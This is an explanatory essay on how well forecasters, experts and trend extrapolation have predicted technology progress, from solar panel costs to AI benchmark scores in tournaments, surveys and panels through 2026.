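Technologies made in small, repeated units tend to have steadier costs. A factory can make millions of nearly identical solar panels a year, so engineers can change the process and see the result within weeks. A nuclear plant takes years to build, and its builders often have to adapt the design to the site and new safety rules. High production volume also smooths the price data, because one bad batch hardly affects the average.

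Small units also spread faster, since each one costs less and carries less risk. But *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that this makes their growth harder to project, because it depends on many local conditions that have little to do with the technology. Forecasters may therefore predict the price of solar panels better than the number installed, which is consistent with what happened in 2026.

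Growing production matters too. Output growing by 44% a year doubles about every 1.9 years. If costs fall by 10% a year, they fall by about 18% with each doubling. But production alone does not guarantee lower costs. After inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, even though people have mined enormous amounts of it. Mining methods have improved, but miners take the easiest coal first, and the two effects have roughly canceled out.

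A trend is also easier to extend if its measure keeps the same meaning. A watt of solar capacity today is comparable to a watt in 1980, but televisions have changed too much since then to be comparable. Nuclear plants have also changed, and part of the rise in their cost came from safety features that older plants lacked.

AI has only some of these advantages. Developers release new models every few months and can test many changes cheaply, but the largest training runs are few and expensive. The measures of progress also keep changing. METR, for example, has changed its tasks twice.

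Specialists can help identify which technologies will improve steadily, even if they forecast costs badly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs to be customized, and the researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, between 83 and 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the check was retrospective and covered only three technologies, all of which had become cheaper.

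### Successes chosen after the fact

People who defend extrapolation often cite computer chips and solar panels, which are famous because their trends lasted. Suppose 100 technologies improve for ten years and 40 of them then stall. If people later discuss only the other 60, extrapolation will seem to have worked every time, when it worked 60% of the time.

This weakens some of the evidence in this section. For example, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test that used transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 to forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the predicted ranges, but transistors are the technology that made Moore's law famous. The energy modellers' solar forecasts were also unusually bad compared with the rest of their record. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the same models and the IEA do better on fossil fuels,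 whose prices have no clear long-run trend.

Studies that choose their sample without regard to the outcome are better evidence. Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they could find suitable data. Meng and colleagues used every technology with both expert forecasts and observed costs, so their sample includes nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond's test is weaker in this respect because they dropped the 13 technologies without a clear fall in costs.

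Even an all-inclusive database overrepresents successes, because people rarely keep ten years of cost records for a product that failed. About 80% of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond started with had clearly become cheaper. Yet Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and finds that the magazine's forecasts were poor. It suggests that the editors paid too much attention to scientific advances and might have done better by looking for products built on components, such as computer chips, that were already improving quickly.

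## Forecasts of AI progress made in 2021 and 2022

The record of AI forecasts is much shorter than the record for solar panels, and begins with a small contest in 2021 about four benchmarks. In a larger tournament in 2022, superforecasters and experts answered a shared set of questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in both. In the tournament, they also overestimated progress in climate technology, and individual forecasters were no more accurate overall than two simple rules.

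### Steinhardt's first contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years.

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, also featured in later forecasts. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The system must produce the answer itself, without a calculator, so guessing hardly helps. Most people would score below 50%. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The other two benchmarks tested whether systems could recognize actions in short videos and objects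 in small pictures altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to nearly double by the following June, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. On both MATH and MMLU, the forecasters had considered scores as high as the actual results very unlikely.

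Google's Minerva model set the new record on MATH on June 30, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The more serious mistake was giving so little probability to a large jump. Few teams had tried MATH by then, and scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly once people work on it. On LAMBADA, an earlier test in which systems guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who used new benchmarks as the reference class would have had reason to give a much wider interval, even without knowing about Minerva.

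This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of generalists with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, who worked without that limit. They had given only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the score actually reached in June 2022.

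AI researchers might have done no better. Steinhardt had thought the contest's MATH forecasts were aggressive, even though he believed he already expected faster progress than the typical machine-learning researcher did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do. This evidence is anecdotal, since few researchers had written down forecasts that anyone could check.

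### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, which was at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark.

He had looked at the overall trend and listed specific ways systems might improve, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. He thought these could easily add 14 percentage points on MATH, and the actual gain was 19. He identified most of the causes but forgot that newer models would also learn from more data.

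Mechanical forecasts would have done worse on MATH. Assuming no change gives 50.3%, which is 19 points too low. Assuming that the odds of a correct answer would improve by the same factor as in the previous year gives 93%, which is 23 points too high. Two data points, one of them a sudden jump, were not enough to establish a trend.

Metaculus forecasters made predictions similar to Steinhardt's but expected slightly faster progress, and he judged that they did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, did well on MATH, with a narrower range that still contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

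Steinhardt also ranked the superforecasters and AI experts from the 2022 tournament, who had forecast the same benchmarks but for 2024. He couldn't check their answers yet, so he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts in place of the actual results. A good forecaster's 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being too low. According to Metaculus, the superforecasters' 95th percentiles had a 25% chance of being too low on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU, compared with 15% and 30% for the AI experts.

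The AI experts' main weakness was overconfidence. Their median forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. But their 95th percentile was 95%, while his was 97.5%. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 7% chance that the result would be higher than 97.5%.

His final ranking put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind's forecasters. The ranking relied on only two benchmarks, and he was judging his own forecasts along with the others. It contradicted his impression from the year before that experts underestimated progress more than the paid forecasters did. He suspected that part of the difference was effort, because his 2022 impression of experts came from hallway conversations, while the experts in the tournament had to write down probabilities and could win money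 for accuracy.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats that could kill a large part of humanity, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade each other. They also wanted to collect short-range forecasts from the same people, so that researchers could later compare their accuracy with their views on the distant future.

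Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risks with the institute. That leaves 80 experts, most of whom worked at universities, research laboratories or think tanks on the risks being forecast. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out, at 51% against 19%.

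Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. The paper reports that the tournament had 59 questions. The institute later counted 172, probably because many questions asked for forecasts at several dates.

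The work was demanding. The call for participants asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for one question about pandemics. Others had trouble following their teammates' hasty notes, or waited a week or more for a reply.

For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organizers promised prizes for accuracy once the outcomes were known. They could not do this for questions about 2100, so they also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Predicting other people's forecasts rewards careful reading of their arguments, but not knowledge that the others lack. This was a serious drawback on AI, because most participants were wrong in the same direction.

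Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

### The AI questions

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the first results. On the AI questions in the table, neither group expected the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters gave them less than half the probability that the experts did.

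| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests whether a system can answer multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

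The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH missed the Minerva result. By the final stage, some participants were citing Steinhardt's contest as a reason not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters raised their forecasts, but they were still too low. Some experts had information that was not public. One participant declined to answer the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before its release.

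The four outcomes are closely related, so they provide less evidence than four separate successes would. The experts' advantage on them does not mean that the experts were extending trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares both groups' forecasts with the figures Epoch AI used in a model of when training runs will be large enough to produce human-level AI. The experts here include specialists in risks other than AI. The second row extends each group's forecast spending growth over the eight years from 2022 to 2030.

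| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Total growth over eight years | 1.6–2.3 times | 1.6–4.2 times | 10–180 times |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

The experts' and superforecasters' ranges for spending overlap heavily, and both are far below Epoch AI's. Most of the experts were closer to the superforecasters than to the trend modellers. They expected AI to improve somewhat faster than the superforecasters did, but few of them can have believed that investment in AI would keep growing at close to Epoch's rates.

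### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

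The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. A forecast of no change would have been very accurate, because the plants running in 2022 already captured about 10,000 tonnes a year. Superforecasters gave low odds to the AI progress that happened, but they expected carbon capture to grow about thirtyfold in two years, so they do not always predict the status quo when they are unsure.

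The climate results also differ from the record on solar and wind power, where specialists were usually too cautious. When energy modellers underestimated solar panels, costs had been falling and production growing for decades, whereas direct air capture had only a few small plants and many planned ones. The number of plants companies have announced is a poor guide to how many will be running in two years, and people close to an industry may hear more about the plans than about the delays.

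### Overall accuracy and the two simple algorithms

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. The gap was not statistically significant. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on the climate questions about hydrogen and carbon capture, which is consistent with the two groups' similar overall accuracy.

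Such differences can easily cancel out in Brier scores, which here run from 0 to 2, where lower is better. On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who gave the average answer of 2.3% would have scored 1.91, and an expert who gave 8.6% would have scored 1.67, a lead of 0.24 for the expert. If the superforecaster then gave 5% and the expert 20% to an event that didn't happen, the superforecaster would gain 0.075, so three such questions would almost wipe out the expert's lead. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events.

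Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat either of two simple algorithms.

The no-change algorithm predicts the latest known value, and the trend algorithm continues the current rate of change. They resemble the zeroth-order and first-order forecasts in the homework example. Their predictions differ only when the value has been changing. If an event has never happened, such as a certain kind of attack, the count has been zero every year, so both algorithms predict zero again.

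According to the institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Simple extrapolation also beat the specialists in Tetlock's first study.

The comparison covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show whether either algorithm is a good way to forecast AI. A rule that does well on questions about attacks and electricity can still do badly on benchmarks. The no-change algorithm would have failed on the Olympiad question, since no AI system had won a gold medal before. Extending a trend would also have been difficult, because there was hardly any record of AI attempts at the Olympiad. For MATH, a trend forecast would have depended almost entirely on how it treated the jump in June 2022.

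Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend. A median removes errors that differ from person to person. If one forecaster predicts a hydrogen price of $6 and another predicts $12, their errors partly cancel around the true price of $7.50. But both groups' medians were well below the true price, and averaging can't correct forecasts that are nearly all too low. It couldn't correct the AI forecasts either, because most participants expected too little progress.

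### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The organizers had hoped that accuracy on questions like these would help show whose forecasts to trust about the rest of the century. Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about that period, and most of all about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

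So far, accuracy has not helped to settle the disagreement about long-run risks. The institute found that the participants who were most and least accurate on the 38 questions held similar views on these risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An earlier, indirect measure had seemed to favor the less worried, because participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. Either that skill is a poor stand-in for accuracy about the world, or 38 questions are too few to show a connection.

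Another problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators, according to the tournament's report. If both groups expect the same thing in 2024, we can't use the outcome to judge which group is right about 2100.

The institute later tried to find questions that would separate them. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes the attempt in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It involved 22 people in two groups, one that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They proposed events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how much each one would change their minds. The most informative event they found was expected to narrow the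 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Estimates of probabilities this small may also be unreliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters and experts have more practice with small probabilities and are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody has measured by how much.

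The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. They include US spending on computer research, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and whether AGI exists by then, which both groups considered unlikely. They will test forecasts made eight years ahead, and there is very little evidence about how accurate anyone is at that range.

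## Forecasts of AI progress made since late 2024

By late 2024, forecasters could see how much earlier forecasts had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and some adjusted. Several hundred people who follow AI closely forecast five benchmarks for 2025, and were almost exactly right about two and too high on one. A broader panel of experts and superforecasters again greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. The best-known scenario of fast AI progress overestimated how fast progress would be, but by a smaller margin.

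### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and from posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

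| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
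| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the AI system starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. A forecast of no change would have been far too low on all five benchmarks.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% too low, and those made afterward had a median about 10% too high. Other people who follow AI closely overestimated the score by more. The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%, and later attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median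 forecast was 66%, from only 15 forecasters.

Some respondents' written explanations help explain the misses. On Cybench, several said the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-Bench Verified, some forecast close to 90%, arguing that scores on the steep part of an S-curve usually rise quickly to the top. This is usually a good argument, and Epoch AI found no clear reason why it failed here.

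About 110 to 150 people per question also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, these intervals contained the outcome between 70% and 87% of the time. They were much better calibrated than the forecasts in most earlier studies, which were overconfident.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group's average score was −0.01 and the second's was 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Higher scores on the survey's scale are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about the longer run. Further results may never show this, because some people with late dates expect benchmarks to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much.

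### Dangerous capabilities

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human help), and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three happened. There was about a 12% chance of that if the medians were right and the events independent, so this is only weak evidence that respondents gave probabilities that were too low.

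The 30% forecast was low mainly because respondents doubted that models could give much help to people with little training. Superforecasters and biologists also underestimated AI in a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match expert virologists on a test of their knowledge. Biologists are well placed to judge how hard such a test is for people, but they have no special knowledge of how fast AI is improving, which mostly determines the date.

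### Mathematics and programming on the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed its members since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress where they differed. Computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists gave much the same answers.

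Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with the results in October 2026. The table combines this comparison with the institute's own figures. The panel forecast scores on the hardest set of LiveCodeBench Pro, which consists of problems from programming contests.

| | Median expert | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | – | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
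| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% | 23% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2030 | 33% | – | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |

The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for that date. AI made as much progress in little more than a year as the typical expert had expected in more than five years.

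Part of the 2026 jump may come from a change in the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some correct answers were previously marked wrong, the earlier scores were too low. But errors in the test can't explain why the median expert predicted a score of only 75% for a date more than four years later.

Extending the trend in the odds of a correct answer would have given a better forecast, but how much better depended on the starting point. The odds slightly more than doubled as the score rose from o3's 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Nine more months at that rate gives a score of 55%. Starting instead from the record of 2% that stood a month before o3 gives nearly 90%. The higher forecast was close to right, but in late 2025 it would have looked like a result of choosing the lowest available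 starting point.

The programming forecasts went out of date within weeks. The panel answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out earlier that year, the best model had solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. A reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's report that, by the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one problem in a set of 15. A forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore amounts to about one more problem. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%, which the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

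With only 15 problems, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so large jumps were likely and a wide interval made sense. The same reader noted that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes GPT-5.2's five a smaller advance than it seems. A quarter of the superforecasters did allow for much higher scores, with medians of at least 60% for 2030.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if read as predictions for the next six to 18 months. The comparison could be biased, because Todd chose the forecasts and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But Todd also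 reports getting some forecasts wrong, and experts also did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

### A question that measured something else

The institute asked LEAP panelists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The first version of the report presented their average answer, a much-quoted 23%, as the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

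A panelist's own probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". For example, a panelist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer to the institute's question would be 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or about 23%. If they misread the question as asking for their own probability, they would answer 10%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, so it is unclear what the average of 23% means.

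The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers had wanted a question they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger replied that the report's five main findings did not depend on this question. titotal agrees that the rest of the report stands, and suggests also asking for the plain probability. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher, which may have nudged people toward expecting more progress. These objections do not affect the benchmark forecasts, whose outcomes anyone can look up.

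### Superforecasters move ahead of the experts

In the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters were no longer more cautious than its experts on several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April 20 to May 11 in which panelists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. This horizon is much shorter than the usual 50% horizon because it requires more reliable work.

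| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also slightly earlier than the experts'. The same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both this survey and the first, on a scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

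Superforecasters may have revised further because they had been more cautious and so had more to correct, or because they tend to update often as news arrives, as they did in the Good Judgment Project. These explanations can't be separated using the survey.

Both groups' forecasts were still low. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.5 hours by the end of the year would require it to double about every seven months, the long-run rate, which had already proved too slow. Doubling every four months would bring it to more than 6 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October considered that forecast on track.

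The panelists also forecast slower growth than the trend in later years. Going from about 3.5 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings. If the superforecasters expected this to take from the end of 2026 until some point in 2028, they expected each doubling to take 10 to 20 months. The same calculation for the experts gives about two and a half to three years per doubling. These doubling times are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, and some panelists may have doubted that METR would have tasks long enough to measure an 8-hour horizon. Still, on either the seven-month or the four-month trend, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach 8 hours by the spring of 2027.

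### Open problems in mathematics

Almost everyone failed to predict AI's progress on unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems. The researchers' median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

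In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, found while working with the company's Claude model, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The researchers' median forecast was therefore 28 years too late for an event that was less than two years away when they made it.

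The panel's forecasts were closer but also too low. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, with a quarter of experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecaster Dan Mayland explained the reasoning behind a higher forecast. Mayland began with the base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, which had been open for roughly a century on average. That is one solution in about 700 problem-years, which implies about a 5% chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining six between mid-2025 and the end of 2030. Mayland was unsure how relevant AI's scores on mathematics tests were to such problems. The largest influence on the forecast was an early 2025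 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. After weighing how seriously to take this, Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The date Hassabis gave was only a few months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, although the announcement came from OpenAI. An outsider relying on the base rate or published test scores would not have known about the work behind his statement. But company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, so a forecaster needs some way to tell which of their claims to believe.

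Mayland gave only 2% for 2027. The question counted only solutions recognized by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The 2% forecast will therefore score very well, even though OpenAI announced its solution 15 months before the deadline. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls this badly wrong, which it was as a judgment of what AI could do. Skilled forecasters read the rules closely because their scores depend on them, but readers who take the resulting number as an estimate of AI's ability will be misled.

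Trend extrapolation does not apply directly to whether AI will solve a famous open problem, because the problem is either open or solved and there is no earlier series to extend. A trend modeller has to guess how high a benchmark score must rise before AI can produce new proofs. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly than they did, and expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

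### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expected the fastest progress, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. It included dated figures for benchmarks, computing power and company finances. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on newer data. At those rates, a year of events in the scenario would take 16 to 18 months.

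The individual results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated the score on this benchmark. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The estimated speedup of research from AI was lower than in the scenario, mainly because its authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

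The grade for the time horizon depends on which forecast it is compared with. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published with the scenario, because that graph contained an error. The average for 2025 also rises from about 65% to 75% if every prediction, rather than every category, gets equal weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, so it is somewhat reassuring that they reported the lower figure as their main result.

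*AI 2027* also described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. Delays are easier to imagine than further acceleration, so the median date is usually later than the most likely one. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace is therefore a smaller error than it would be if the scenario were a median forecast.

By the same measure, progress on FrontierMath was more than four times as fast as the panel forecast. The median expert expected the score to reach 75% in about 65 months, and it took at most 15. On this evidence, the dates in *AI 2027* were off by less than the panel's mathematics forecast, but that forecast covers a single benchmark on which the panel did unusually badly, while the figures for *AI 2027* average over many predictions.

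### When AI would match superforecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated a trend to predict when AI would forecast as accurately as superforecasters. Through its ForecastBench project, the institute regularly asks AI systems for probabilities on 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction sites, and software generates the other half from data such as economic statistics and share prices.

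Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, compared forecasters using a version of the Brier score in which lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101. Superforecasters had scored 0.081. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

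The LEAP panel soon forecast the same event, and superforecasters again expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. The linear extrapolation had predicted parity about four months too late. A separate extrapolation for the software-generated questions had predicted June, and AI reached parity on those in May. Alexander (2026) remarks in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected parity in 2026 or 2027.

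However, the line and the result are not quite comparable. The models from 2025 worked from simple prompts without access to the news, while Cassi AI's system searches for recent information, breaks each question into parts and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute opened this leaderboard to outside entries only in October 2025, so part of the progress came from a new kind of entrant. It had warned at the time that better-equipped systems would probably do better than its results suggested.

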